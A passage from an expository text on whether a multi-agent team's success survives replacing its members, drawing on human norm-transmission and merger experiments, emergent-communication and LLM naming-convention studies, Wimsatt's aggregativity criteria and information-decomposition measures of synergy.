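Step 3 is the usual cross-play test. Step 4 needs both measurements because a team could regain the same score whether the newcomer learns the old code, the others adopt the newcomer's habits, or they all settle on a new code.

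### An invented team with complete turnover

In an invented example, four agents sort parcels for four destinations and use four signals to tell one another where each parcel goes. An experimenter replaces the agents one by one.

| Original members left | Score just after the replacement | Score 20 episodes later | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (before any replacement) | – | 200 | Original |
| 3 | 60 | 190 | Original |
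| 2 | 60 | 190 | Original |
| 1 | 60 | 190 | Original |
| 0 | 60 | 190 | Original |

Twenty episodes after a replacement, the team is back to 95 per cent of its original score, even in the last row, where none of the agents that invented the code remain. A zero-shot test alone would have produced only the scores of 60, which come from the first episode after a replacement. The experimenter would have concluded, correctly for that episode but not for later ones, that the team loses 70 per cent of its score whichever member leaves, and that its success depended on a fit between these particular agents.

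The experimenter also needs to know how well four novices would do without experienced partners, and which code they would adopt. If they also reached 190 within 20 episodes, the old members may have taught the newcomers nothing useful. Four signals can stand for four destinations in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, so a fresh team choosing at random would match the original code about once in 24 attempts. If most fresh teams chose that code, perhaps because it follows alphabetical order, its survival would be poor evidence that anyone had passed it on.

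How often members are replaced also affects how well the team seems to do. If the score rises steadily from 60 to 190 over the 20 episodes after each replacement and then stays at 190, a team that loses a member every 20 episodes would average about 125 points, while one that loses a member every 200 would average about 184.

### An arbitrary norm under replacement

Psychologists used gradual replacement long before anyone applied it to trained agents. In 1961 Jacobs and Campbell based an experiment on an optical illusion in which a stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move. People are unsure how far it moves, so they rely on what others say. MacNeil and Sherif, in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, report that Jacobs and Campbell planted collaborators who posed as participants and claimed that the light had moved 15 or 16 inches. People tested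 without these collaborators said about 4 inches.

In one version, three collaborators sat with one real participant. After each round of estimates, a new participant replaced one collaborator, so the fourth "generation" consisted entirely of real participants. The estimates fell sharply towards the natural level in every version of the experiment, although Jacobs and Campbell had thought that a tradition so firmly established might last. The number of collaborators made little clear difference.

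Jacobs and Campbell's explanation was that each newcomer gave estimates slightly closer to the natural level than the older members did. Such small steps add up quickly. If each generation closed a quarter of the remaining gap, the initial gap of 11.5 inches (from 15.5 to 4) would shrink to less than 3 inches after five generations.

MacNeil and Sherif suspected that the planted norm had been too implausible. Natural estimates varied over about 7 inches, whereas the collaborators all said 15 or 16. In their own experiment, with groups of four high-school students, the collaborators' estimates also covered a 7-inch range, from 9 to 15 inches for a moderate norm and from 15 to 21 for an extreme one. The collaborators left one by one, and eight generations of real participants followed.

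| Generation | Moderate norm: average estimate | Moderate norm: estimates in range | Extreme norm: average estimate | Extreme norm: estimates in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, with three collaborators | 11.8 inches | 98% | 17.4 inches | 95% |
| First without collaborators | 11.2 inches | 91% | 15.9 inches | 63% |
| Fourth without collaborators | 9.9 inches | 72% | 8.2 inches | 5% |
| Eighth without collaborators | 7.3 inches | 27% | 6.5 inches | 2% |

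Groups that never included a collaborator averaged between about 4 and 6 inches throughout.

If the longest-serving member left each time, nobody in the fourth generation without collaborators had ever heard one speak. Yet 72 per cent of the estimates in the moderate groups were still in the planted range, although the norm was slowly weakening. The extreme norm had almost disappeared by then, but the average estimate of 8.2 inches was still well above the natural level.

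By the eighth generation, the differences between the natural, moderate and extreme groups were no longer statistically significant. MacNeil and Sherif ran only two groups per condition, so they could easily have missed a small lasting effect. They also placed participants twice as far from the light as Jacobs and Campbell did, so the wider range may not be the only reason their norms lasted longer. The comparison between their moderate and extreme norms is safer, since both spanned 7 inches and differed only in their distance from the natural level.

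Participants in these experiments gained nothing by agreeing, so the experiments tracked a convention but produced no team score. MacNeil and Sherif also describe a 1971 experiment by Weick and Gilfillan that comes closer to teamwork. Three men who could not communicate each chose a number from 0 to 10, and the three numbers had to add up to a target. At least 25 procedures would work. The researchers assigned each group either an easy procedure or a complicated one and replaced one member at a time for 11 generations.

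Groups with a complicated procedure had switched to an easier one by the fourth generation. Groups with an easy procedure kept it to the end, although others would have been just as easy. So an arbitrary habit survived turnover when the alternatives were no better, much as players in the lever game have no reason to switch from one 1.0 lever to another. However, the researchers told every newcomer which procedure the group used, so the men did not have to teach it to one another.

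### Merging two private codes

In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure* (2003), Weber and Camerer let people develop their own code and measured how much a new partner slowed them down. Students worked in pairs, called "firms", and everyone had the same 16 pictures of offices. The "manager" described eight of them in a given order, the "employee" had to pick them out, and both earned more if they finished quickly. They swapped roles after every round.

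Pairs averaged 249 seconds in the first round and 48 in the twentieth, because their descriptions had shrunk to short names. One pair began with a long account of three people looking at charts on two computers and ended up saying just "PowerPoint". Another pair's name for the same picture was "Guy hunching".

Weber and Camerer then merged pairs of firms in 11 sessions. In each merged firm, one manager described the pictures to two employees at once, a former partner and a newcomer from the other firm. The average time rose from 48 to 130 seconds. The newcomers took 146 seconds in the first round after the merger, but the former partners also slowed down, to 114. One pair had named a picture "Uday Rao" after a professor who taught them both. The newcomer had never heard of him, so the manager had to find another description, which also delayed the former partner.

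Five other groups had worked in threes from the start and were as fast as the pairs, so the extra listener does not explain the delay.

The merged groups recovered quickly. By the fourth round, after about seven minutes of play, the newcomers were as fast as the former partners. In the last five of the ten rounds, the average time was 61 seconds, compared with 52 in the five rounds before the merger. A test that ended after one round would have shown only that a new partner almost tripled the time.

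Even the first merged round was much faster than the first round of the experiment. Practice had cut the pairs' time by 201 seconds, from 249 to 48, and the merger added back 82, so about 60 per cent of the gain survived. Some of the gain probably came from knowing the pictures and having practised describing them, which would help with any partner. The rest depended on the private names.

Before the merger, participants predicted that the merged groups would take an average of 69 seconds, but the groups took 86. Afterward, participants blamed the delay on members of the other firm rather than on the conflicting names. An experimenter who concludes from a mixed team's low score that the newcomer is incompetent makes a similar mistake.

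The completion times do not show whether the newcomers learned the manager's names or the three people agreed on new ones. The "Uday Rao" case suggests that at least some names changed. The experiment included only one merger per group, so it cannot show whether a code would remain in use after everyone who invented it had left.

### Training together and training alone

Groups can also come to depend on knowing which member knows what, which psychologists call a transactive memory system. Lewis and Herndon (2011) describe a 1995 experiment by Liang and colleagues in which groups learned to assemble electronic equipment. Groups whose members had trained together remembered more of the procedure, and coordinated and performed better, than groups whose members had trained individually. Liang and colleagues attributed this to the transactive memory systems that the groups had developed by training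 together.

This is weaker evidence about replacement than the picture experiment, because the two sets of groups differed in how they had learned as well as in whether their members knew one another. People may learn assembly better in groups. A stricter test would train everyone in groups and then reshuffle half of them, so that only some participants would still be working with the people they had learned with.

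### Replacing agents that invent a language

In 2019, two studies gradually replaced agents in populations of neural networks that invent a way to communicate. In these "emergent communication" experiments, the agents start with meaningless symbols and earn a reward for using them successfully.

*Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* (Li and Bowling, 2019) trained a speaker and a listener together. The speaker sees one of 32 objects, each with one of eight colours and one of four shapes, and sends two symbols. The listener picks the object from five candidates. In the main experiment, Li and Bowling kept the same speaker but replaced the listener with an untrained one every 6,000 training steps, using 50 listeners in all.

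After each replacement, the success rate dropped to 20 per cent, the rate expected from guessing, then rose above 85 per cent before the next replacement. When the speaker addressed several listeners at once and the researchers replaced one at a time, the rate dropped less, to about 55 per cent with two listeners and 82 per cent with ten. Averaging can explain this difference even if newcomers did no better in larger groups. If the experienced listeners are right 90 per cent of the time and the newcomer only guesses, the average is (90 + 20) / 2 = 55 per cent with two listeners and (9 × 90 + 20) / 10 = 83 per cent with ten. The newcomer's own score therefore needs to appear beside the team's.

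The speaker's code became more structured when its listeners were repeatedly replaced. Li and Bowling measured structure with topographic similarity, a correlation that is high when similar objects get similar messages. A code with one symbol for each colour and one for each shape scores 1. The average rose to 0.59 with repeated replacement but fell to 0.51 when the speaker kept a single listener throughout training. The codes also became easier to teach. Li and Bowling stopped the speaker's learning and trained 30 new listeners with it. Listeners learned faster from speakers that had already taught many others.

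Li and Bowling think the speaker changes its code because an untrained listener lowers its reward. Their training method also rewards random choices, as in Forkel and Foerster's Hanabi experiments, and this bonus matters more when the main reward is low. The speaker therefore experiments and may drop parts of the code that are hard to learn. When only one of ten listeners is new, the other nine still understand the old code, so the speaker has little reason to change it. Structure stayed at about 0.56 when Li and Bowling replaced the ten listeners one at a time, but rose to 0.59 when they replaced all ten at once.

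Gradual turnover therefore protected the existing code, while abrupt turnover led to a better one. Whether a team's code survives is an incomplete measure of its robustness, because a team may also recover well by giving up a code that newcomers find hard to learn.

Li and Bowling never replaced the speaker, so the code could have survived in that one agent. Cogswell, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission*, replaced agents in both roles. Five agents asked questions about an object's colour, shape and style, and five answered. Each game paired one questioner with one answerer at random. At regular intervals the researchers replaced one questioner and one answerer, chosen by one of three rules: at random, oldest first, or usually the worst performer. When the oldest agents left first, none of the original ten remained by the eighth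 and last generation.

The researchers then checked whether the newcomers had learned the language from the others. For each pair of answerers, they compared how likely the two were to use each symbol in the same situation, then averaged the differences over all pairs. Answerers from populations with turnover used symbols much more similarly than answerers trained in separate pairs, which could resemble one another only by chance. In one population, a recently added answerer and an older one led the questioner to the same mistakes, for instance about green circles.

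This comparison is useful only together with the score, because untrained agents also looked very similar when they all used symbols almost at random. The measure compares agents that were present at the same time, so it shows that newcomers learned from older agents but not that the eighth generation still used the first generation's code. Showing that would require comparing those two generations directly.

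The replacements also improved the language. The researchers had kept certain combinations of attributes, such as green and dotted, out of training. In the best set-up, turnover raised accuracy on objects with these combinations from 13 to 46 per cent. The choice of which agents to replace made little difference. Cogswell and colleagues mention a third study from the same year, by Dagan, Hupkes and Bruni, in which turnover also made the agents' language more effective.

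### Naming conventions among language models

Language models have since let researchers study conventions in populations that need no further training. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, formed groups of 24 agents from a single model. In each interaction, two randomly selected agents each chose one of ten letters as a "name". They gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent saw only its own last five interactions and was not told that it belonged to a group.

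Early matches were rare, but with three of the four models tested, the whole group was using one name by round 15. The oldest model, Llama-2-70b-Chat, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed on a name and then kept using it indefinitely.

This experiment includes a form of turnover, because each agent remembers only its last five interactions. Five interactions after the group agrees on a name, an agent has a record of five successes but not of how the agreement came about, and the name still lasts. This is a milder test than replacing the agents with novices, since the same agents remain and all run on the same model.

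Some evidence suggests that novices would adapt quickly. In games with only two names, one tested model repeated its first choice 99.4 per cent of the time after a match and switched 97.3 per cent of the time after a mismatch. A novice that joined a settled group would therefore nearly always have the right name by its second interaction. The established members would probably keep theirs, since they would have had several successes and only one failure.

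Ashery and colleagues tested the opposite kind of newcomer, agents that always use a rival name and never learn. When there were only a few of these agents, the group ended up divided. All the others switched to the rival name once the number of these agents passed a threshold, which depended on the model and the name. A group's convention can therefore survive some members who refuse to follow it, but a large enough minority can replace it even if nobody leaves the group.

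The experiments with these agents also show why a group whose members have been replaced needs to be compared with fresh groups. When the agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, groups always settled on "A", because individual agents already preferred it. If an experimenter replaced every member of such a group and the newcomers still used "A", the experimenter couldn't tell whether they had learned it from the others or chosen it on their own. Even when individual agents had no initial preference, groups chose some names more often than others. Testing novices one at a time would miss this bias, so the comparison has to use whole groups of novices.

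### Where the comparison with people fails

Weber and Camerer's newcomers caught up within minutes because people keep learning as they work. Most trained agents in the substitution tests have fixed policies and cannot learn from further games with a new partner, so the human results do not suggest that these agents would have adjusted with more time.

Agents with a memory can adapt to some extent without further training, as some language models did in the ten-round Cat and Dog game. Ashery and colleagues' agents adapted using the record of past choices in their prompts. But an agent that loses its memory after each game has to adapt all over again, even to the same partner.

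Even when trained agents keep learning, they may need far more practice than people. Li and Bowling gave each new listener 600,000 games of training (6,000 steps of 100 games), while Weber and Camerer's newcomers needed three rounds. The people also shared a language before they invented their short names for the pictures, so if a newcomer didn't understand "PowerPoint", the manager could describe the picture in full. Li and Bowling's speaker had only the symbols that the new listener did not yet understand.

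Researchers working with trained agents must also decide which members keep learning. If only the newcomer learns, it has to adapt to the old code because the other members can't change. If every member learns, the code may shift towards the newcomer's habits or break down, as it could in a human group. A code that survives while every member is learning is stronger evidence that the group passes it on, provided that new groups rarely develop the same code independently.

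## Whether the success belongs to the collective

Suppose two cooks score 200 points together, but the score falls to 60 when a stranger replaces one of them. Three observers could accept these scores and still disagree about what makes a success collective. One concludes that the success belonged to the pair, since neither cook could repeat it with someone else. Another says the two were never a real team, because a real team would survive the loss of a member. A third blames the cook who stayed, who apparently cannot cope with anything new.

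### Three explanations of the same collapse

The first observer can appeal to the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 book *Convention*. Roughly, Lewis counts a pattern of behaviour as a convention in a group if nearly everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it as long as they do, even though another pattern would have worked as well. British drivers keep to the left because other drivers do. On this analysis, nobody can have a convention alone. A Hanabi player who takes a red hint to mean "discard" has only a habit until a partner gives red hints with that meaning.

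Agents from separate runs sometimes settle on the same convention. Success then depends on belonging to the group of agents that share it, not on being in one particular pair. Trained agents also fit Lewis's analysis of convention only partly. The drivers in his example would switch to the right if everyone else did, but an agent with a fixed policy and no memory keeps sending the same signals even when its partner misreads all of them.

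The second observer expects a group to outlast its members, as companies and orchestras do. Christian List and Philip Pettit defended the idea of group agents in *Group Agency* (2011). Ludwig's *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* describes their position as the view that a group can be a genuine rational agent if a well-designed decision procedure keeps its judgments consistent. Simple majority voting doesn't guarantee this. Suppose one cook believes there are onions and a free pot, another believes there are onions but no free pot, and a third believes there is a free pot but no onions. By majority vote, the group would accept that there are onions and that there is a free pot, but deny that there are both.

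If a group is an agent because of its procedure, it could continue with new members who follow the same procedure. A trained pair usually has no procedure apart from its two policies, and replacing a partner removes one of them. On this view, the collapse that follows is evidence that the pair was never a group agent.

The third observer has good evidence from Overcooked. In the Forced Coordination layout, training agents from more varied starting situations closed most of the performance gap, so much of the drop there probably came from individual agents having too little experience.

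However, this explains only why the mixed pairs failed. Explaining why the intact pairs had succeeded requires separate evidence. A surgeon who can work only with her usual nurse may lack flexibility, but the success of her earlier operations may still have depended on the nurse.

### Wimsatt's test for organisation

The philosopher William Wimsatt asks when a whole is more than the sum of its parts. He starts from the opposite case, a property that is a mere aggregate. Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, gives four conditions for this:

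- The property stays the same if somebody rearranges the parts or exchanges some of them for equivalent parts.
- Adding or removing parts changes at most the amount of the property.
- The property stays the same if somebody takes the system apart and puts it together again from larger groups of parts.
- The parts do not help or hinder one another in producing the property.

Mass meets all four conditions, but very little else does. Even volume fails, because salt and water take up less room together than apart.

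Wimsatt calls a property emergent if it fails any of the conditions, which means it depends on how the parts are organised. An emergent property in this sense can still be explained. The oscillation of an electronic oscillator is emergent because none of the parts oscillates alone, but an engineer can calculate its frequency from the parts and the wiring.

Partner substitution tests the first condition. Wimsatt illustrates this condition with ideal amplifiers connected one after another. If four of them multiply a signal by 2, 3, 4 and 5, they multiply it by 120 in total, whatever their order. If an engineer connects some of them side by side, the result depends on which amplifier is where, and only those in equivalent positions can be swapped without changing it. A team whose score collapses after a swap resembles the second circuit. By Wimsatt's criterion, the collapse is evidence that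 the success belongs to the collective, because it shows that the score depended on how the members fitted together.

The criterion applies only if the old part and the new one are equivalent. A bad cook is not equivalent to a good one, so a lower score after swapping them is not evidence about organisation. The experimenter has to decide in advance what "equivalent" means. The collapse in the mixed Hanabi pairs' scores counts as evidence if it means "equally good with its own partner", but those pairs are not a valid test if it means "follows the same convention".

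The result can also depend on what the experimenter treats as a part. Wimsatt (1997) makes this point about systems in general in *Aggregativity*. In a team of four made up of two pairs, each with its own private signals, replacing one agent may ruin the score while replacing a whole pair does no harm.

Replacing parts can also have different effects from rearranging them. An oscillator still works if an engineer replaces its capacitor with another of the same rating, but not if the engineer wires the same parts differently. A property can therefore depend heavily on how the parts are organised and still survive every such replacement. In a team, the equivalent of rewiring is having the existing members swap jobs.

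Wimsatt's amplifier example also shows why a collapse does not prove that the members shared a convention. Real amplifiers miss very weak signals and run out of power with strong ones, so their order matters even in a simple chain. Agents also work well only in a certain range of situations. If a stranger leads an agent outside that range, the score fails Wimsatt's first condition even though no conventions have clashed. So the third observer's explanation is compatible with the claim that the original score depended on organisation.

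### From organised groups to group minds

In *Recognizing group cognition*, Theiner, Allen and Goldstone (2010) apply this idea to human groups. They argue that groups have cognitive capacities that depend on how they are organised and go beyond the sum of what their members can do. They call group cognition emergent in the sense Wimsatt (1986) introduced in *Forms of Aggregativity*.

One of their examples is a number game that 106 people played in 18 groups. A computer picked a number from 51 to 100, and each member of a group entered a number from 0 to 50. The group won when its numbers added up to the target. Over repeated games, some players learned to react strongly to feedback while others hardly changed their numbers. Groups whose members differed more in this way improved more.

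Theiner and colleagues also discuss the transactive memory systems of people who have trained together, and they take the better results of such groups as support for the claim that the group itself has a memory. Someone who thinks a real group must survive new members could cite the same results as evidence that these people were not a real group.

Ludwig thinks that arguments of this kind don't show that a group is an additional agent alongside its members. To say that a group solved a crossword means only that there was one solution to which every member contributed. He compares the argument to a claim about lifting a piano. A person who lifts a piano alone is the agent of the lifting, but it doesn't follow that a group that lifts one is itself an agent.

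Ludwig's objection does not refute Wimsatt's criterion, because a score can depend on how the members fit together even if the team has no beliefs or intentions of its own. A collapse in the score after a partner is replaced can be good evidence of that dependence, but not of a group mind.

### Why the criteria disagree

Wimsatt's criterion concerns whether a result depends on how the parts are arranged, while the demand for persistence concerns whether a group, with its own way of working, continues when its members change.

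Surviving the replacement of its members is not enough to make a group a collective. Replacing every stone in a pile with another of equal mass leaves the pile's mass unchanged, because that mass never depended on how the stones were organised. A persistent group has an organisation that new members can take over. They may need time to learn it, so the score can fall at first and recover later.

| | The old way of working continues or returns | The old way of working is lost |
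|---|---|---|
| The score falls at first | The members worked in an organised way and the group can pass it on | The organisation depended on these members |
| The score does not fall | Newcomers fit into existing roles or already share the team's habits | The members do well without a particular way of working |

A team can depend on its organisation, and that organisation can still persist when members are replaced. The moderate norm in MacNeil and Sherif's experiment lasted for several generations after the people who introduced it had left, although it eventually faded. A first-meeting test with agents that cannot learn provides almost no evidence about whether a team's organisation would persist in this way.

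### When a team survives the swap

If a newcomer does as well as the old partner, it may seem that the success belonged to individuals. But a cook may need a partner without needing any particular one. Let J_alone be the score without a partner, J_new the score with an unfamiliar partner and J_own the score with the agent's own partner. Then

J_own = J_alone + (J_new − J_alone) + (J_own − J_new)

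The first bracket is the gain from having a partner at all, and the second is the further gain from having the usual one. In Forced Coordination, a lone cook cannot complete a soup, so J_alone is zero. The table applies the formula to Gessler and colleagues' averages.

| Training | Alone | Gain from an unfamiliar partner | Further gain from the usual partner | Intact team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 0 | 138 | 61 | 199 |
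| Added starting situations | 0 | 193 | 7 | 200 |

After training with added situations, the cooks' success depended almost entirely on having a partner and hardly at all on which of the ten agents that partner was. However, the formula only describes the scores. It does not divide the credit between the cooks, because each cook's skill contributes to every score above zero.

Even with these figures, a team can survive a swap for more than one reason. Two hypothetical teams work in a kitchen where one cook could do everything. In the relay team, one cook fetches ingredients and the other cooks and serves. In the parallel team, both cooks make whole soups side by side. Each team loses only 10 points when an equally skilled newcomer replaces one of its cooks. The scores in the table are invented.

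| Test | Relay team | Parallel team |
|---|---|---|
| Intact team | 200 | 200 |
| Equally skilled newcomer | 190 | 190 |
| One cook alone, after practising the whole job | 90 | 100 |
| Fetcher's place, or one of the two places, left empty without further practice | 10 | 100 |
| Newcomer that can do little except fetch | 180 | 110 |
| The original team in a new kitchen | 170 | 170 |
| Two equally skilled strangers in the new kitchen | 90 | 170 |

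The solo scores show that each relay cook also performs well alone. When the fetcher is removed, the other cook waits for ingredients that never arrive. This reveals how they divided the work, which the solo scores by themselves would not have shown.

An unskilled newcomer does well in the relay team because the remaining cook does the difficult work and leaves it a clear job. The team's score with the newcomer needs to be compared with its score when the place is left empty, since a strong partner might be earning most of the points alone. By this comparison, the newcomer adds 170 points to the relay team but only 10 to the parallel team.

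When the whole relay team moves to a new kitchen, it still beats two equally skilled strangers by 80 points, so its division of labour is useful outside the kitchen where the cooks learned it. If the team had done no better than the strangers, it might have learned only a fixed sequence of movements.

The experimenter can also let the strangers keep playing. If they reach 170 within a few games, the division of labour is easy to discover, and the original team had little special to pass on. If they stay at 90 but improve quickly when one of them works with an experienced relay cook, that cook is probably passing on something useful.

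### Looking for structure without replacing anyone

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for organisation inside intact groups. Ten agents, all running on the language model GPT-4.1, played a version of the number game. Each agent guessed a number from 0 to 50, and the ten guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses and did not know how many others there were. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

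The agents need to behave differently from one another to win reliably. If all ten make the same guess, the total is always a multiple of ten. With a target of 137, they might alternate forever between all guessing 13, for a total of 130, and all guessing 14, for a total of 140. They could succeed if seven guessed 14 and three guessed 13, but nobody tells them who should guess which number.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended narrowing down the range. The second also gave each agent a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

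One of his tests compares what the whole group and its separate members reveal about the next round. Let V_t be the group's error in round t, and let X_k,t be how far agent k's guess was from an equal share of the target. The score is

S = I(V_t; V_t+1) − [I(X_1,t; V_t+1) + … + I(X_10,t; V_t+1)]

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive score means that the group's current error predicts its next error better than the members' guesses do when each is considered separately and the results are added. If all ten guesses carry the same information, the formula subtracts it ten times, so the score can be negative even in a group with real structure.

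Such scores can also be positive by chance, especially in short games, so Riedl compared them with scores from shuffled data. One kind of shuffle reassigns the guesses within each round to different agents. This leaves the group's total unchanged but removes any pattern in who guessed what. It resembles swapping members of the group, except that no agent can react to the swap. Another kind rearranges short blocks of rounds, which breaks longer patterns over time.

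Only about 3.5 per cent of groups passed the test individually at the usual significance level, fewer than the 5 per cent or so expected by chance alone. The result became highly significant only when Riedl combined the evidence from all the groups, so the test offers little basis for calling any single team a collective.

A second test checked whether two agents' current guesses together predict their next guesses in a way that neither does alone. It was positive for 37 per cent of groups with the plain prompt, 44 per cent with personas and 18 per cent with the instruction to think about others. Riedl still considers the last set of groups the most integrated, because they were the only groups in which three agents' guesses together predicted the group's next error clearly better than shuffled data did. Adding a third agent to the most informative pair made little difference in these groups,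 which suggests that the agents were aligned in pairs rather than in a more complex arrangement.

Some of these findings depend on how the data are analyzed. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three categories instead of two and compared them with a simple model of agents that ignore one another, only the groups told to think about others passed the second test. With a different correction for trends over time, those same groups were the only ones that failed it.

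Success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts, although the groups seem to have worked in different ways. In a further analysis, neither shared nor complementary information predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014).

These tests can reveal structure that swapping an agent would miss. In the plain condition, all ten agents have the same model and instructions, so they can differ only through chance variation in their answers and the histories that followed. Replacing one with a copy that receives the same record of earlier rounds would therefore leave the team essentially unchanged. A swap would reveal more if the copy didn't receive that record.

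### Why synergy alone does not settle the question

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, want researchers to call a system's behaviour emergent only if tests of this kind support the claim. They divide the information that two members' actions, X₁ and X₂, carry about an outcome Y into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

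Redundant information is available from either member, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from both together. Riedl and Rosas consider synergistic information about the outcome necessary for emergence.

The robots that must swerve to the same side are a simple example. Suppose each robot comes from a different training run and is equally likely to have learned to swerve left or right. Knowing which way one robot swerves doesn't help an observer predict whether the two will crash, but knowing both directions is enough to predict it with certainty, so the one bit of information about the outcome is entirely synergistic.

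If both robots in an intact pair always swerve left, they never crash. Their actions then have no uncertainty about the outcome to reduce, so all four parts are zero. The measure cannot detect a convention that never varies, even if success depends on it completely. Exchanging partners adds the missing variation by bringing together robots with different habits, so substitution and information measures work best together.

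Riedl and Rosas point out that synergy is fragile, since the failure of one element can destroy it, while redundant information survives because other elements also carry it. We would therefore expect a team that relied on synergy to collapse when a member is replaced. But a team can also collapse because it lost unique information, as when the only cook who knows the recipe leaves. If any competent newcomer who can see the recipe restores the score, the team needed the information but not that particular cook.

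The definition can matter a great deal when people work with AI. In an earlier study, people improved their answers even to questions the AI could not answer alone, so they can't simply have copied its answers. Riedl and Rosas attribute the gain to synergy, even if the AI only helped people recall something they already knew. Someone asking whose knowledge produced the answer might credit the person instead.

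The proposal also leaves researchers to decide what counts as a part, which outcome matters and how to measure redundancy. The available definitions of redundancy are based on partly incompatible requirements. A full decomposition becomes impractical with six or more sources, so Riedl's tests with ten agents used pairs, triplets and summary scores. The 2026 paper's evidence about groups of language models comes from Riedl's own earlier experiment, so it is not independent confirmation.

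### Success without pursuing a goal

A team can have synergy and a high score without trying to achieve anything as a team. Theiner and colleagues give the example of people walking across a lawn between university buildings. Walkers tend to follow visible tracks, and each walker makes the track more visible. Under the right conditions, the resulting network of paths connects the buildings with close to the shortest possible total length. Theiner and colleagues say the group solves a difficult mathematical problem, although nobody in it knows what the problem is.

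Ludwig disagrees, because nobody was trying to minimise the length of the paths. He argues that someone who stumbles on a treasure chest during a walk has not solved the problem of how to pay off a mortgage. In his view, a system solves a problem only if it represents the problem and intentionally takes steps to solve it.

It is hard to tell whether a trained team meets this standard. An experimenter can more easily test whether the team corrects its course when something goes wrong:

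1. Let the intact team play until its score rises at a steady rate.
2. Disturb the game, for example by blocking the usual route to the pots or holding one cook still for 20 timesteps.
3. Measure whether the team returns to its earlier rate, and how.
4. Repeat the test with disturbances that the agents did not meet in training.

A high score does not guarantee that a team will recover from an obstacle. Published Overcooked agents that could make soup got stuck when there were plates on the counters, a problem that a person would easily deal with.

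A team can succeed without being able to correct its course, and the reverse can also happen. In the number game, ten agents that all follow the same search rule lower their guesses after "too high" and raise them after "too low", but they may never reach the target because they all correct by the same amount.

How the team recovers also matters. If a cook finds another route to the onions, the correction may be entirely its own, but if its partner responds to the delay by fetching them, the team has reorganised the work. Even this would not satisfy Ludwig, since each cook might just have its own goal of delivering soup. It would show that the members adjust to one another to maintain the result, not that the team has a goal of its own.

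### From results to conclusions

The table lists the conclusions that different combinations of results can support if the experimenter has repeated the tests with enough independently trained agents.

| Pattern of results | Supported conclusion | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The mixed team does badly, and so does the newcomer with every other partner | The newcomer lacks skill | Whether the old team depended on particular members |
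| The mixed team does badly, both agents do well with their own partners, and they read the same signal differently | The mixed team has conflicting conventions | Whether the task can be done as well without them |
| Wider practice without new partners raises the mixed team's score | The agents had too little experience | Whether the practice also made their habits more alike |
| The mixed team does well, and its members do about as well working separately | Individual ability explains most of the success | How the members would work on a task that needs a team |
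| The mixed team does well, but a member alone does badly | The task needs a team, but not particular members | Whether newcomers fit into roles or already share habits |
| The score falls and recovers, and the team keeps a code that new teams rarely invent | The group can pass on its way of working | Whether the code would survive complete turnover |
| The score falls and recovers, but nobody compares the codes | The team can absorb a newcomer | Who adapted to whom |
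| The intact team does well but cannot recover from a disturbance | The team succeeds at the task without reliably pursuing the result | Whether one member or the whole arrangement is at fault |

Hu and colleagues' self-play agents for Hanabi fit the second pattern. Their private codes were specific to particular teams, but the results of other-play suggest that a high score did not require those codes. This does not show that the success was individual, because Hanabi players depend on someone else's hints. They need a partner who shares enough of their understanding, though not necessarily the one they trained with.

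The Overcooked results differ by kitchen. Forced Coordination fits both the third and the fifth pattern, since wider practice made the cooks nearly interchangeable although each still needed a partner. Coordination Ring fits the third pattern only partly, because wider practice left much of the gap unexplained. In Cramped Room, changing partners barely lowered the score, but each cook might have been capable alone, or all of them might have learned the same routine. Comparing their solo scores with the team's score, and testing the intact teams with obstacles, would help show which.

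Xie and colleagues' experiment with TeamTR fits the seventh pattern, since the score fell after the replacement and recovered with further training. The team evidently depended on some of the replaced member's habits. When the newcomer learned these habits in advance, the researchers taught them, so the result does not show that the teammates could have passed them on. It would also help to know how many of the problems the newcomer, Qwen3-8B, could solve alone. If it did as well as the whole team, cooperation might have contributed little to the later success.
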